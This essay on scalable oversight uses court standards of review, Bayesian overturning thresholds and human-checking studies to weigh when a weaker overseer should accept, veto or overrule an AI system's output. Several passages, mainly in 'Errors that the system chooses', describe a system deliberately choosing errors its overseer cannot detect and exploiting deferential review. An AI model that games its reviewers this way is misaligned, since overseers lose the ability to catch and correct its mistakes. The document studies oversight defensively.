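# Deference or fresh review: who must show error when a weaker overseer checks an AI system's output

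## How appeal courts review decisions, and the question for AI oversight

When someone means to act on an AI system's work, an overseer, who may be a person or another model, has to decide whether to accept it. If the overseer can do the task as well as the system can, checking is ordinary proofreading. Checking is harder when the overseer is weaker, meaning less able than the system at the task. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check, using methods that keep working as the systems improve.

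Suppose a county health officer asks an AI system whether a town well caused a run of stomach illness. The system returns sixty pages of case mapping and statistical modeling and concludes that the well is safe. The officer can follow the argument, but she could not have built the model herself and would need weeks to try. She could approve the analysis, redo the work by her own methods and rely on her own result, circulate the analysis and wait for an objection, or keep the well shut until the system proves its conclusion to her. Letting a wrong output stand is a false acceptance, which here would have people drinking contaminated water again. If she sets aside or withholds a correct output, that is a false rejection, and the town would haul water unnecessarily.

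Appeal courts have long faced a version of this choice. When the losing side appeals a trial judge's decision, judges who were not in the courtroom must decide how much weight to give that decision. Lawyers call the rules for this "standards of review".

### The standards of review

US federal appeal courts mostly use three standards. They review questions of law, such as what a statute means, de novo, meaning they decide the question as if for the first time and give the trial judge's answer no weight. They review a judge's findings of fact for clear error, which leaves most findings in place. They review rulings that the law leaves to the judge's choice, such as whether to accept a late brief, for abuse of discretion, overturning them only when the choice was unreasonable. One appeal can involve all three standards. *What is the standard of review for a determination of law*, from the legal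 research vendor Alexi, quotes *Rust v. Commissioner*, a 1992 tax case in which the Ninth Circuit reviewed the tax court's legal conclusions de novo, its findings for clear error and its sanctions for abuse of discretion.

The standards of review are less distinct in practice than their names suggest. Georgetown Law's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019), a handout for students, describes a continuum without clear boundaries and warns that courts vary widely. Some appellate judges have suspected that there are really only two degrees of review, deference and no deference. This two-way division is also the useful one for AI. An overseer conducting fresh review decides the matter anew and gives the system's output no weight, while one conducting deferential review lets the output stand unless someone shows an error of a specified seriousness.

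Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 52(a)(6) governs how appeal courts review findings of fact by a judge sitting without a jury. The Fifth Circuit (2016), the federal appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, quoted the rule's current wording. Findings "must not be set aside unless clearly erroneous", whether they rest on oral or other evidence, and appeal judges must take into account that the trial judge was better placed to decide which witnesses to believe.

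The standard definition of "clearly erroneous" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1948). A finding is clearly erroneous, even if some evidence supports it, when a reading of the whole record leaves the appeal judges with a "definite and firm conviction" that the trial court made a mistake. They cannot overturn a finding just because they would have decided the other way.

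In *Gypsum* itself, the U.S. Supreme Court set aside a trial court's finding as clearly erroneous. The government had accused makers of gypsum board of using patent licenses to fix prices across the industry, and the trial court found that the evidence did not establish a common plan. Most of the witnesses had denied acting in concert, but documents from the time contradicted them, and many of the witnesses had written those documents. The Supreme Court gave the denials little weight, although the trial court had seen the witnesses and the justices had not. The justices could read the documents as well as anyone. Similarly, if the analysis gave one date for a repair to the well and the maintenance log gave another, the health officer could be sure of that mistake without understanding the statistics.

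### One finding under two standards

A hiring dispute in North Carolina shows how much depends on the standard of review. In 1975 Bessemer City needed a recreation director. Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, and Donald Kincaid, a 24-year-old who had recently graduated in physical education, both applied. The four men on the selection committee voted for Kincaid and the one woman voted for Anderson, who sued for sex discrimination. The trial judge found, among other things, that Anderson was better qualified. In the judge's view, the job covered many kinds of recreation for citizens of all ages, and Anderson had the wider background, with experience in teaching, hospital recreation, civic organizations, bookkeeping, music and crafts.

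The Fourth Circuit read the same record, in which the candidates' backgrounds were essentially undisputed. It saw the job as mainly running an athletic program, thought training or experience in athletics mattered most, and concluded that Kincaid was better qualified. It rejected two further findings and reversed the judgment.

In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fourth Circuit had in effect weighed the evidence de novo, or afresh. The justices found neither court's reading of the evidence illogical or implausible, and would have been inclined to uphold either one if a trial court had adopted it. The Fourth Circuit had decided for itself that Kincaid was better qualified than Anderson, but clear-error review asks only whether the trial judge could reasonably find that Anderson was better qualified. The justices concluded that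 the judge could, so the finding stood, along with an award of $30,397 in back pay and $16,971.59 in attorney's fees. In a one-sentence opinion, *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the Fourth Circuit then affirmed the judgment it had earlier reversed.

The rule's drawback is that it protects plausible findings even when they are mistaken. The U.S. Supreme Court did not claim to know better than the Fourth Circuit what had happened in Bessemer City. If the trial judge had preferred Kincaid on the same evidence, that finding would very probably have survived too, because the first decision stands when the evidence permits two answers.

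Deferential review can still be thorough. Justice Powell agreed with the result in *Anderson* but wrote separately because he feared that busy appeal courts would take the ruling as permission to skim. He saw nothing wrong with the Fourth Circuit's meticulous review of the whole record. In his view, the court's mistake was to overturn the trial court's findings because it disagreed with them. An overseer can likewise study an AI system's output line by line and still leave it in place when they merely disagree with it.

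Disagreement between judges is still some evidence of error. In *Cooper v. Harris*, a redistricting case before the U.S. Supreme Court, a state court and a federal trial court had reached different findings. The justices accepted that a finding is more likely to be plainly wrong if some judges disagree with it. But they held that both courts' findings might be permissible, and that they had to decide only whether the federal court's were.

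### Burden, threshold and default

Discussions of "deference" tend to conflate three settings that an overseer can adjust separately. The burden is the duty to persuade the overseer, and whoever bears it loses if neither side shows anything. The overturning threshold is how strong the evidence of error must be before the overseer sets the output aside. The default is what happens to the output when neither side has shown anything.

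Patent law separates the default, the burden of proof and the standard of proof. Section 282 of the US Patent Act presumes a patent valid, which is the default, and puts the burden of establishing invalidity on the party that asserts it. In *Microsoft Corp. v. i4i Ltd. Partnership* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this party must prove invalidity by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than the "more likely than not" of ordinary civil cases. A lower standard would have been compatible with the same default and burden.

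Lawyers also separate the duty to bring forward some evidence (the burden of production) from the duty to convince the court (the burden of persuasion), and a party may have the first without the second. Microsoft argued before the U.S. Supreme Court, among other things, that the presumption of validity settled only who had to produce evidence. For an AI overseer, the duty to persuade matters more, because a capable system can nearly always produce some evidence.

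The burden of persuasion can shift from one party to the other on appeal. At trial, Anderson had to show that discrimination was more likely than not. After she won, the city had to show clear error on the same facts, which is a higher threshold.

The health officer must make the same choices. She could require anyone who doubts the analysis to show that it is probably wrong, or that it is almost certainly wrong. Which standard to use depends on how often she and the system each make mistakes and how much harm each kind of mistake does. She must also decide what happens if nobody has objected by Friday. The well could open, stay shut, or follow a default that neither side would have asked for, such as opening for washing but not drinking until new samples come back.

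A low threshold offers protection only if someone objects, because it reduces what an objector must show. If no one objects, the default alone determines what happens to the well.

### Why appeal courts defer

The best-known reason for deference is that the trial judge saw the witnesses. The U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on this reason in *Anderson*. Auddie Boone, the woman on the committee, testified that only Anderson was asked about a spouse's feelings, but she also recalled making a "comment" to Kincaid about his new bride. The trial judge took the comment as a joke, while the Fourth Circuit took it as proof that at least one man had been asked too. The Supreme Court thought it impossible to tell from a paper record who was right, because so much depended on her tone of voice. When a judge believes one coherent witness over another and no outside evidence contradicts the story, an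 appeal court can almost never find clear error. But a judge cannot protect a finding just by calling it a judgment of credibility. An appeal court can still overturn it because of documents or an internal inconsistency, as in *Gypsum*.

That reason does not apply when all the evidence is on paper, so several appeal courts had reviewed findings based on such evidence de novo. The majority in *Anderson* rejected the practice, but Justice Blackmun declined to join that part of the opinion because the case did not require the Court to decide the question. Rule 52(a) has since gained the phrase "oral or other evidence", which settles the question in the majority's favor.

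The majority justified deference on documents with reasons that did not depend on demeanor. It said that trial judges gain expertise from regularly finding facts, and that repeating their work on appeal would very likely add only negligibly to accuracy "at a huge cost in diversion of judicial resources". It also said that the parties have already put their effort into persuading one judge, and that requiring them to persuade three more is too much. The opinion offers no measurements to support the claim about accuracy, which is a judgment from experience. That judgment is believable where the second reader is about as able as the first and has the same record or a poorer one.

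Courts also want disputes to end, even though this lets some wrong decisions stand. In a 1957 U.S. Supreme Court case about a late rehearing, a justice writing separately counted about 191 untimely applications since 1948, against 10 instances in which the Court had acted out of time. He connected this record to the principle that litigation must end at some definite point. People need to know when they can safely rely on a decision, and this is as true of the townspeople waiting on the well as it is of litigants.

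### Where the comparison with AI fails

The argument that deference saves work also applies to AI, since the health officer would spend weeks repeating work that the system could redo in minutes. The argument that deference improves accuracy is less secure, because it depends on the reviewer normally being at least as able as the court below. Appeal judges could have tried the case themselves, but they defer because the trial judge saw the witnesses and has more practice at finding facts.

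When an overseer is less capable than the system, her disagreement with it is weaker evidence that it erred, which is a reason to defer. Her failure to spot an error is also weaker evidence that none exists, which is a reason not to rely much on her approval. The *Gypsum* test depends on the reviewer's own firm conviction that a mistake was made. An officer who cannot follow the modeling may never form that conviction, however bad the model is, or may form it because she has misunderstood a correct step. Both problems grow with the capability gap, which is how far the system's ability at the task exceeds hers. Courts are closer to her position when they review expert agencies, whose technical judgments they often cannot repeat.

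The trial judge is also supposed to be neutral, and written reasons may be less reliable when their author is not. In *Anderson*, the judge announced the result and then asked Anderson's lawyer to draft detailed findings. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that lawyers may overreach and exaggerate when they draft findings after learning that they have won. It still accepted the findings because the city had been able to respond at length and the judge's final version differed considerably from the draft. An AI system writes both the answer and the reasons for it. If its training has left it with aims of its own, such as winning approval whether or not it is right, its reasons may resemble the lawyer's draft more than the judge's considered findings. Deference is then riskier than it is in court, because a deferential overseer lets the system choose whenever the evidence permits two answers,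 and a system with a preference can choose the same way every time without committing a clear error.

Courts also rely on advocates to point out errors. Bessemer City had lost more than $47,000, so it had a motive to look for flaws in the findings, and its lawyer knew how to find them. If the city had raised no objection, that would have been some evidence that the findings were sound. But if the health officer circulates sixty pages and hears nothing, the most likely explanation may be that nobody read them.

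Researchers study oversight with and without an opposing model. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer before an overseer who hears no opposing case. Experimenters sometimes assign the model its answer, right or wrong. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for, which is closer to what happens when someone asks an AI system a question and then asks it to explain. In debate, two models argue against each other before an overseer who decides. Researchers hope that debate lets a weaker overseer recognize a flaw once an able opponent has pointed to it, even if she would never have found it alone. A second model might tell the health officer that the analysis ignored the delay between drinking the water and falling ill, and she would then have to decide whether that objection was sound.

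## When an overseer's disagreement justifies overturning an output

Even if the health officer finds the second model's objection fairly convincing, the case for setting the analysis aside depends on the system's error rate and on the harm of rejecting a correct analysis or accepting a wrong one. The same objection may be too weak to justify overturning the output of a more reliable system.

### The threshold formula

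Let p be the probability that the output is right, judged before the officer considers the evidence of error. Let L be the likelihood ratio of that evidence, or how many times more likely the evidence is if the output is wrong than if it is right. Suppose 40% of wrong analyses ignore the delay between drinking the water and falling ill, and 10% of right ones also ignore it because the delay happened not to matter. If the evidence of error is that the analysis ignores the delay, then L is 4.

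The odds that the output is wrong start at (1 − p)/p. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the evidence multiplies those odds by L. Accepting the output does harm only if it is wrong, and setting it aside does harm only if it is right. The officer should therefore set it aside when the probability that it is wrong, times the cost of a false acceptance, exceeds the probability that it is right, times the cost of a false rejection. Rearranged, this gives the overturning threshold:

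L > p/(1 − p) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a false acceptance)

If p is 0.9 and the two errors are equally bad, L must exceed 9 to justify overturning the analysis. For the objection about the delay, L is only 4. Of 1,000 such analyses, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The flaw appears in 90 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones, so an analysis that has it is still right 69% of the time.

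The default can also change when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a false acceptance is 20 times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold at p = 0.9 drops to 0.45. Evidence with an L of 1 favors neither side, so a threshold below 1 means the officer should keep the well shut even if nobody has objected. Acceptance is the default only if p/(1 − p) exceeds 20, which means p must be above 20/21, or about 95.2%. Below that level, she needs evidence in the output's favor before she can release it.

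The legal scholar Louis Kaplow reached the same balance in *Burden of Proof* (2012) by considering tribunals that permit or prohibit future conduct, for example by granting licenses or approving mergers. If a tribunal demands slightly less evidence before prohibiting something, the benefit is the number of harmful acts, times the probability that a harmful act produces evidence of just that strength, times the net gain from stopping one. The loss is the corresponding product for benign acts, with the net loss from stopping one in place of the net gain. The best threshold makes the two products equal. Replacing harmful acts with wrong outputs and benign acts with right outputs gives the formula above.

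Kaplow's numerical examples show how much the starting frequencies of harmful and benign acts matter. In one, a tribunal sees 20 harmful acts and 100 benign ones, and evidence of a certain strength appears in 10% of the harmful cases and 5% of the benign ones. That makes 2 harmful cases and 5 benign ones, so an act with this evidence against it is probably benign, even though the evidence is twice as likely to come from a harmful act. In another, there are 200 harmful acts and 25 benign ones, and the evidence is four times as likely to come from a benign act. That makes 4 harmful cases and 2 benign ones, so the act is still probably harmful. If a system's outputs are bad often enough, an overseer should likewise reject an output even after seeing evidence in its favor.

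Kaplow mainly objects to standards of proof that set a probability and ignore the consequences. He thinks it would be absurd for doctors to treat every illness once the chance of disease reaches 50%, regardless of how the treatment affects the sick and the healthy. An examiner should also want to be surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary one. He adds that high stakes alone do not justify a stricter standard, because multiplying the harm from both kinds of mistake by the same number doesn't change the balance between them. If the town doubled in size, both possible mistakes about the well would do roughly twice as much harm, and the officer's threshold would stay the same.

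A fixed standard also becomes harder to meet as the system improves. Some lawyers loosely equate "clear and convincing evidence" with a 75% probability, which, as Kaplow shows, multiplies the required likelihood ratio by three. An overseer who demanded a 75% probability of error would need a likelihood ratio of 27 against a system that is right 90% of the time, and 297 against one that is right 99% of the time. She would probably also get worse at finding evidence that strong as the system improved.

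### Substituting an answer or withholding one

Often the only evidence of error is that the overseer reached a different answer. Suppose the question has two possible answers, the system is right 90% of the time, and the officer, working alone, is right 70% of the time. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so that she is no likelier to err on the questions the system gets wrong than on the others. Over 100 questions, the results would be:

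| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 63 | 27 |
| System wrong | 7 | 3 |

The overseer and the system disagree on 34 questions, and the system is right on 27 of them, or 79%. The likelihood ratio of her disagreement is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, but it would have to exceed 9 to justify overturning the system's answer. If she substitutes her own answer whenever they disagree, every final answer is hers, and accuracy falls from 90% to 70%.

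She could instead use her disagreement as a veto, releasing an output only when their answers match. Of the 66 outputs on which they agree, 63 are right, so the accuracy of what she releases rises to 95.5%. But she withholds the other 34% of outputs, most of which are correct.

The evidence is equally strong whether the officer substitutes her own answer or withholds the output, but a false rejection does different harm in each case. If she wrongly substitutes her answer, she puts a wrong answer into use, which may be as bad as letting a wrong output stand. If she wrongly withholds an output, she causes only delay or extra work. Vetoing the outputs she disagrees with is better than accepting everything when a false acceptance does more than 27/7, or about 3.9, times as much harm as a false rejection. Above 21 times, even outputs she agrees with are too risky, and she should withhold everything.

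This makes a weak overseer useful when the harm of a false acceptance, relative to a false rejection, falls in a middle range. If a false acceptance is again 20 times as harmful, an output needs at least a 95.2% chance of being right to justify releasing it. The system alone is right only 90% of the time, but the outputs that the overseer independently agrees with are right 95.5% of the time, which is just enough to release them.

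If the system improves to 99% while she stays at 70%, it is right in about 98% of their disagreements. Her veto would still stop seven in ten errors, but only one output in a hundred would be wrong, and she would withhold about 30 in every hundred. The veto is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does more than 42 times as much harm as a false rejection. If an overseer is right only half the time on a two-answer question, her veto would withhold half the outputs without improving the rest.

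### Overruling only when confident

The officer may be right much more often than 70% of the time on some questions. She may know the town's pipes, or notice a date in the analysis that contradicts the maintenance log. Suppose she is confident in 10% of cases and right in 98% of those, and the system's accuracy on these cases is its usual 90%. If she overrules the system only when she is confident, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 98%, or 90.8%.

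Over 1,000 outputs, she would overrule the system about 12 times, correcting 10 errors and introducing 2. Her confident disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.02, or 49, well above the 9 she needs. When the two errors are equally bad and the question has two answers, the formula reduces to the rule that she should overrule the system only on a class of cases where she is more accurate than it is. Her average accuracy can be far below the system's as long as she can identify those cases. The next section covers evidence on whether human overseers can do this.

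As the capability gap grows, fewer disagreements justify overturning an output. If the system is right 99% of the time, the same confident officer would lower accuracy from 99% to 98.9% by overruling it. She would do better to use her confident disagreements as a veto or as a reason to ask for more evidence.

### Combining several weaker reviewers

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied how a group should vote when its members share a goal but differ in their ability to identify the right course of action. The problem goes back to Condorcet's work of 1785. Their later paper, *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, restates their result that, when members vote independently on two symmetric alternatives, the best rule is a weighted majority in which each member's weight is proportional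 to the logarithm of their odds of being right.

The system's odds are 9 to 1 and the officer's are 7 to 3, so their weights, the natural logarithms of those odds, are about 2.2 and 0.85. Adding log odds is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios, so this weighting gives the same result as the threshold formula when both kinds of error are equally bad. If two independent reviewers of the officer's ability both disagree with the system, their combined likelihood ratio is 5.4, which is below the 9 needed to overturn it. A third raises the ratio to 12.7, which is enough. If the officer and two such colleagues overruled the system only when they were unanimous, accuracy would rise from 90% to 91%, a small gain for three people's work. Overturning a system that is right 99% of the time would take six such reviewers in agreement.

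When the most able member's weight exceeds that of all the others combined, the group should follow that member. *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules* calls this the "expert rule" and establishes the exact conditions under which it is optimal. If that member is the AI system, the rule means deferring to the system whatever the reviewers think. The rule applies only to choices between two answers, and a group that can also withhold an answer may still benefit from its weaker members' votes.

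### When checking is worth its cost

Checking takes time even when it changes nothing. If the officer has to study all 1,000 outputs to find the cases in which she is confident, she gains a net 8 right answers, or one for every 125 reviews. Unless one more right answer is worth that much work, she should spend her time on something else.

The economist Steven Shavell (2010) modeled a court appeal system in which society gains from correcting mistaken decisions and loses from the costs of appeals. Below a certain probability of reversal, an appeal is not worth hearing because its expected benefit is less than its cost. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) argued that litigants have information about which decisions are wrong, and that a right of appeal lets society use it because the higher court hears only the cases they bring. On this argument, courts can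 cheaply find the cases worth hearing, and appeals may correct errors at lower cost than making every trial more careful.

The officer could use the same approach if someone affected by the analysis could tell when it was wrong, and that person's objection might then be evidence in itself. Edward Schwartz criticized Shavell for assuming that appeal judges look only at the trial and infer nothing from the fact that somebody appealed. In *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, Shavell (1996) did not find the criticism damaging to his model. For an AI overseer, the strength of this evidence depends on who objects. If people object to 30% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, an objection has a likelihood ratio of 3 before the overseer reads it. The ratio is 1 if a model objects to everything because its developers told it to.

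### Errors that the overseer and the system share

The 95.5% accuracy of the veto depends on the officer and the system making independent errors. The officer may have learned epidemiology from the same textbooks that the system trained on, and the same data may mislead them both. The table below keeps the system at 90% and the officer at 70%, and varies how often she makes the same mistake as the system when it is wrong.

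| Share of the system's errors that she repeats | Likelihood ratio of her disagreement | Outputs withheld | Accuracy of released outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 2.3 | 34% | 95.5% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 28% | 91.7% |
| 75% | 1.0 | 25% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 22% | 88.5% |

If the overseer repeats three-quarters of the system's errors, her disagreement says nothing about whether an output is wrong, and her veto withholds a quarter of the outputs without making the rest more accurate. If she repeats 90% of the errors, her disagreement makes it more likely that the system is right, and her veto leaves the released outputs less accurate than the system's outputs as a whole. Her own accuracy is 70% in every row, so testing her alone would not show which row described her. To find out, someone would have to check her verdicts on outputs already known to be wrong.

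Some evidence on how far AI models share errors comes from Gorbett and Jana (2026), *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. They had one language model answer questions, then measured how low a probability a second model assigned to the words of each answer. They scored this signal by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the signal averaged 0.73, against about 0.6 for the answering model's own uncertainty. The signal rose most when only the answering model was wrong, so it could catch confident errors that the answering model's uncertainty missed.

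The signal failed when both models were missing the same knowledge. In one pairing on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the two models' accuracies were within a percentage point. The second model's surprise scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Across the TriviaQA pairings, the signal was better when the second model was much more accurate than the first. On MMLU the size of that advantage made no significant difference, and Gorbett and Jana concluded that models from different families make different confident errors, so a peer can be a good enough checker.

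A weaker overseer should take only a little encouragement from that conclusion. In every pairing, the checker was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so the experiments did not directly test a weaker checker. In one of their best results on MMLU, the two models were the same size, but the checker was right on 72% of questions and the answering model on 56%. The models were also small by current standards, with at most about 8 billion parameters.

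### A success rate from easier tasks

The value of p has to describe outputs like the one under review. Developers usually measure a system's accuracy on questions with known answers, which tend to be easier. Suppose the system is right on 99% of solved outbreaks but only 60% of outbreaks as complicated as this one. If wrongly overturning the analysis is as bad as wrongly accepting it, an officer who relies on the first figure will demand a likelihood ratio above 99, when anything above 1.5 should be enough. The objection about the delay, which has an L of 4, would lower the probability that the analysis is right from 99% to about 96%, or from 60% to about 27%.

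The officer's own accuracy can mislead her in the same way, so she needs to know her accuracy and the system's on the same class of cases. If she is right on 70% of ordinary questions, her disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 2.3, which seems enough to overrule a system that is right 60% of the time. But if she is right on only 55% of hard outbreaks, the ratio for those cases is 1.2 and she should let the output stand.

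Selection can cause the same problem. In Kaplow's analysis, the relevant frequencies are those of the cases that reach the tribunal. If a clerk approves the routine analyses and forwards only the puzzling ones to the officer, the system's average record overstates p for those forwarded analyses. A later section describes how an overseer can estimate p through fresh review of a random sample of outputs.

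### Errors that the system chooses

So far, the system's errors have been accidental. A system with its own aims might choose its errors, and it would do best to choose ones the officer cannot see. Suppose it is still wrong 10% of the time, but only where she will agree with it. If she still wrongly disagrees with 30% of its right answers, her veto withholds 27% of outputs, all of them correct. The accuracy of what she releases then falls to 86.3%, compared with 90% if she accepted everything.

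She would not learn this from her past record. If she had caught 70% of the system's accidental errors in tests, she would take her agreement as good evidence that an output was right. But that figure covers only accidental errors, which differ from the ones she now faces. A larger capability gap makes the problem worse because the system can choose from more errors that she cannot see.

Training could have a similar effect without the system intending it. If developers reward a system for outputs that the officer approves, training will tend to remove the errors she catches and leave the ones she misses. In the independent example, removing the 7 errors she catches in every 100 outputs would raise the system's accuracy to 97%. But she would share every error that remained, so her veto could no longer catch any. Kaplow describes a related effect in law, where the standard of proof changes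 how people behave and therefore which cases reach the courts. A stricter standard can weaken deterrence and prompt more investigations, and in some settings more innocent people end up convicted. The threshold formula assumes that p and L stay the same when the overseer adopts a threshold, so an overseer whose decisions feed back into training has to measure both again.

### Should a layperson's own reasons count at all?

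Philosophers have debated the more basic question of whether someone who recognizes a better judge should give her own reasons any weight. Joseph Raz argued that the directives of a legitimate political authority replace the reasons a person would otherwise act on. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea to belief in the pre-emption view, which Christoph Jäger summarizes and then objects to in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). On this view, someone who realizes that an authority believes a claim should believe it too, and the fact that the authority believes it should replace all her earlier reasons. On the total-evidence view, which Jennifer Lackey defends, a layperson should treat an expert more like an advisor and weigh the expert's opinion together with everything else she knows.

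An officer who follows the pre-emption view gives her own reasons a likelihood ratio of 1 in the formula, while one who follows the total-evidence view uses whatever ratio they actually have. The formula is a total-evidence rule, but it allows that her reasons may add no evidence once she knows the system's answer.

Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, explain why the officer's own reading of the evidence might be worth nothing. On their account, when a layperson learns what an authority believes, she has good reason to think the authority has already evaluated her evidence, and evaluated it better than she could. She should therefore stop relying on that evidence directly. If the system had the list of sick households and modeled it properly, the officer's impression of the same list may add nothing, and including it would count the same evidence twice.

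But the officer's evaluation is not worthless just because the system's is better. In the example with independent errors, the system is much better than she is, yet her disagreement lowers the probability that it is right from 90% to 79%. Her reasons add nothing only if, given the system's answer, she is as likely to disagree when it is right as when it is wrong. That happens when she repeats 75% of its errors, as in the table above. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, also argue formally that pre-emption is false under reasonable assumptions of reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. The argument for pre-emption also depends on the authority having the evidence. If the officer learned by telephone this morning that the pump house had flooded, the system has not evaluated that.

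The two views often lead to the same decision. If the officer must choose between two answers and both kinds of error are equally bad, she should keep the system's answer when it is 79% likely to be correct, just as she would at 90%. The views differ when she can withhold the output and a false acceptance is worse than a false rejection. If it is five times as bad, she should release an output only when it is at least 83% likely to be correct. She would then release every output under the pre-emption view, but withhold those she disagrees with under the total-evidence view. Counting a false rejection as one unit of loss, the errors in 100 outputs would total 50 units under the first policy and 42 under the second.

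Pre-emption does better when the officer overestimates her own accuracy. If she believes she is right 95% of the time but is really right 70% of the time, she will give her disagreement a likelihood ratio of 19 and overrule the system whenever they differ. Accuracy then falls to 70%, whereas it would have stayed at 90% if she had ignored her own reasons. This is a reason to use pre-emption as a working rule for overconfident people, even if the pre-emption view is wrong about what evidence supports. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower version, on which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. That resembles the policy of overruling only when confident.

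In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey objects that if an expert's word replaces a person's own reasons, the victim of an exploitative expert must also set aside her reasons for thinking that something is wrong. An overseer who follows the pre-emption view faces the same danger from a system that chooses its errors, because she has agreed in advance to disregard whatever she notices. The total-evidence view protects her only from errors she has some chance of noticing. If the system chooses errors she can't notice, she has no contrary reasons to weigh, and both views lead her to accept the output.

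Expert judgments that strike a layperson as outrageous are another hard case for pre-emption. *Preemptive Authority* argues that outrageousness alone is no reason to reject a judgment, since some outrageous judgments are true, but that a defender of pre-emption can still explain why a layperson should reject others. In the formula, the weight of apparent absurdity depends on how often wrong and right outputs look absurd to the officer. If 20% of wrong outputs and 1% of right ones do, absurdity has a likelihood ratio of 20, which justifies overturning at equal costs and p = 0.9. As the gap between the system's ability and hers grows, more of its right outputs will look absurd to her. Once 5% of them do, the ratio falls to 4, which is too low to justify overturning if the other values stay the same.

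Philosophers have begun to apply the dispute to AI. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) finds significant limitations in pre-emption and proposes that users treat an AI authority's output as one contributory reason and combine it with their own independent reasons. It also says that users should keep assessing the system's reliability and defer actively and reflectively. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) takes the other side in the general debate and defends an account of authority meant to escape Lackey's criticisms. The officer still needs to know how accurate the system is on cases like hers and how often her own objections turn out to be correct, and neither position supplies those numbers.

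## Whether a weaker overseer's own check beats accepting the answer

An overseer's check is worthwhile only if it leaves her with better answers than the system gave. Researchers can test this by having people check a model's answers to questions with known answers, then comparing their final scores with what they would have scored by accepting every answer. Many experiments instead compare people who have a model's help with people who have none, which can show that the model helps people but not that their checking improves on the model's answers.

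### Questioning the model

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, made the harder comparison in two studies. In the first, 192 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers arranged them so that the model, when asked directly, had answered three of each person's four correctly. They told everyone that the model was right most of the time but not always.

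Participants first answered alone and estimated the probability that they were right. They then questioned the model as much as they liked, without looking anything up elsewhere, and gave a final answer. The instructions suggested ways to test the model's answers, such as clearing the conversation and asking again to see whether the answer changed. The median time was about seven minutes per question.

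People working alone got 55% right, little better than a coin toss. After questioning the model, they got 71% right. They would have got 75% right by accepting all of the model's answers, and the difference between 71% and 75% was statistically significant.

Each participant met one question that the model had answered wrongly, which makes 192 such cases, and people finished with the right answer in 72 of them. Combined with the overall score, that implies roughly the following split:

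| Person's final answer | Model had been right | Model had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 | 72 |
| Wrong | 103 | 120 |

So checking corrected 72 wrong answers and spoiled about 103 right ones. People disagreed with 37.5% of the model's wrong answers and about 18% of its right ones. Disagreement was therefore about 2.1 times as likely when the model was wrong as when it was right. If a system is right 75% of the time and both kinds of error are equally bad, this likelihood ratio must be above 3 to justify overturning an answer.

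The same disagreements would have worked better as a veto. If an overseer had withheld every answer that the participant finally rejected, about 80% of the remaining answers would have been right. The veto would have withheld 23% of all answers, most of them correct. It is worthwhile if a false acceptance does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a false rejection.

Not all of the 72 rescues reflect skill. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had answered wrongly when the researchers first asked. A few participants were right only by luck, having misclicked or learned nothing useful. In 40 cases, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a more advanced model, which might deceive competently or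 make errors that are consistent with one another. A person with no knowledge of the subject would then have very little basis for judging its answers.

Half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before they began asking questions. Earlier psychological research had found that considering the opposite reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. Participants who read both arguments moved less toward the model's answer. They scored 73% overall, against 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant overall benefit. In an exploratory analysis, they were more accurate when the model was wrong. That result needs repeating, but it suggests that a weak overseer benefits from hearing the case against an answer, which is the idea behind debate.

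The paper names gpt-4-0613 when it introduces this study and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 when it describes the method. Both models date from 2023, and a current system would probably answer many more of these questions correctly, which would make it harder for checking to beat simply accepting the answer. If people still changed 18% of right answers to wrong ones and corrected 37.5% of wrong answers, their checking would improve accuracy only if the system was right less than about 68% of the time. With a system that was right 95% of the time, they would lower accuracy to about 80%. People who knew of the better record would presumably change fewer answers, so the actual loss should be smaller.

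### Research with the answer in view

Seven minutes without a reference book gives people little chance to check an answer, so the second study gave them more time and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already done a small version of the task reliably. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. For each question, they recorded a first probability, read an answer and explanation from gpt-4-0613, recorded a second probability, searched the web for about 20 minutes without AI tools, and recorded a final probability. The set-up was open consultancy, and the model was again right 75% of the time.

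Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that the same model had written to help them check its answer. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without the list. The lists may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert to useful information. The freelancers spent a total of about 1,700 hours on research, but they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer.

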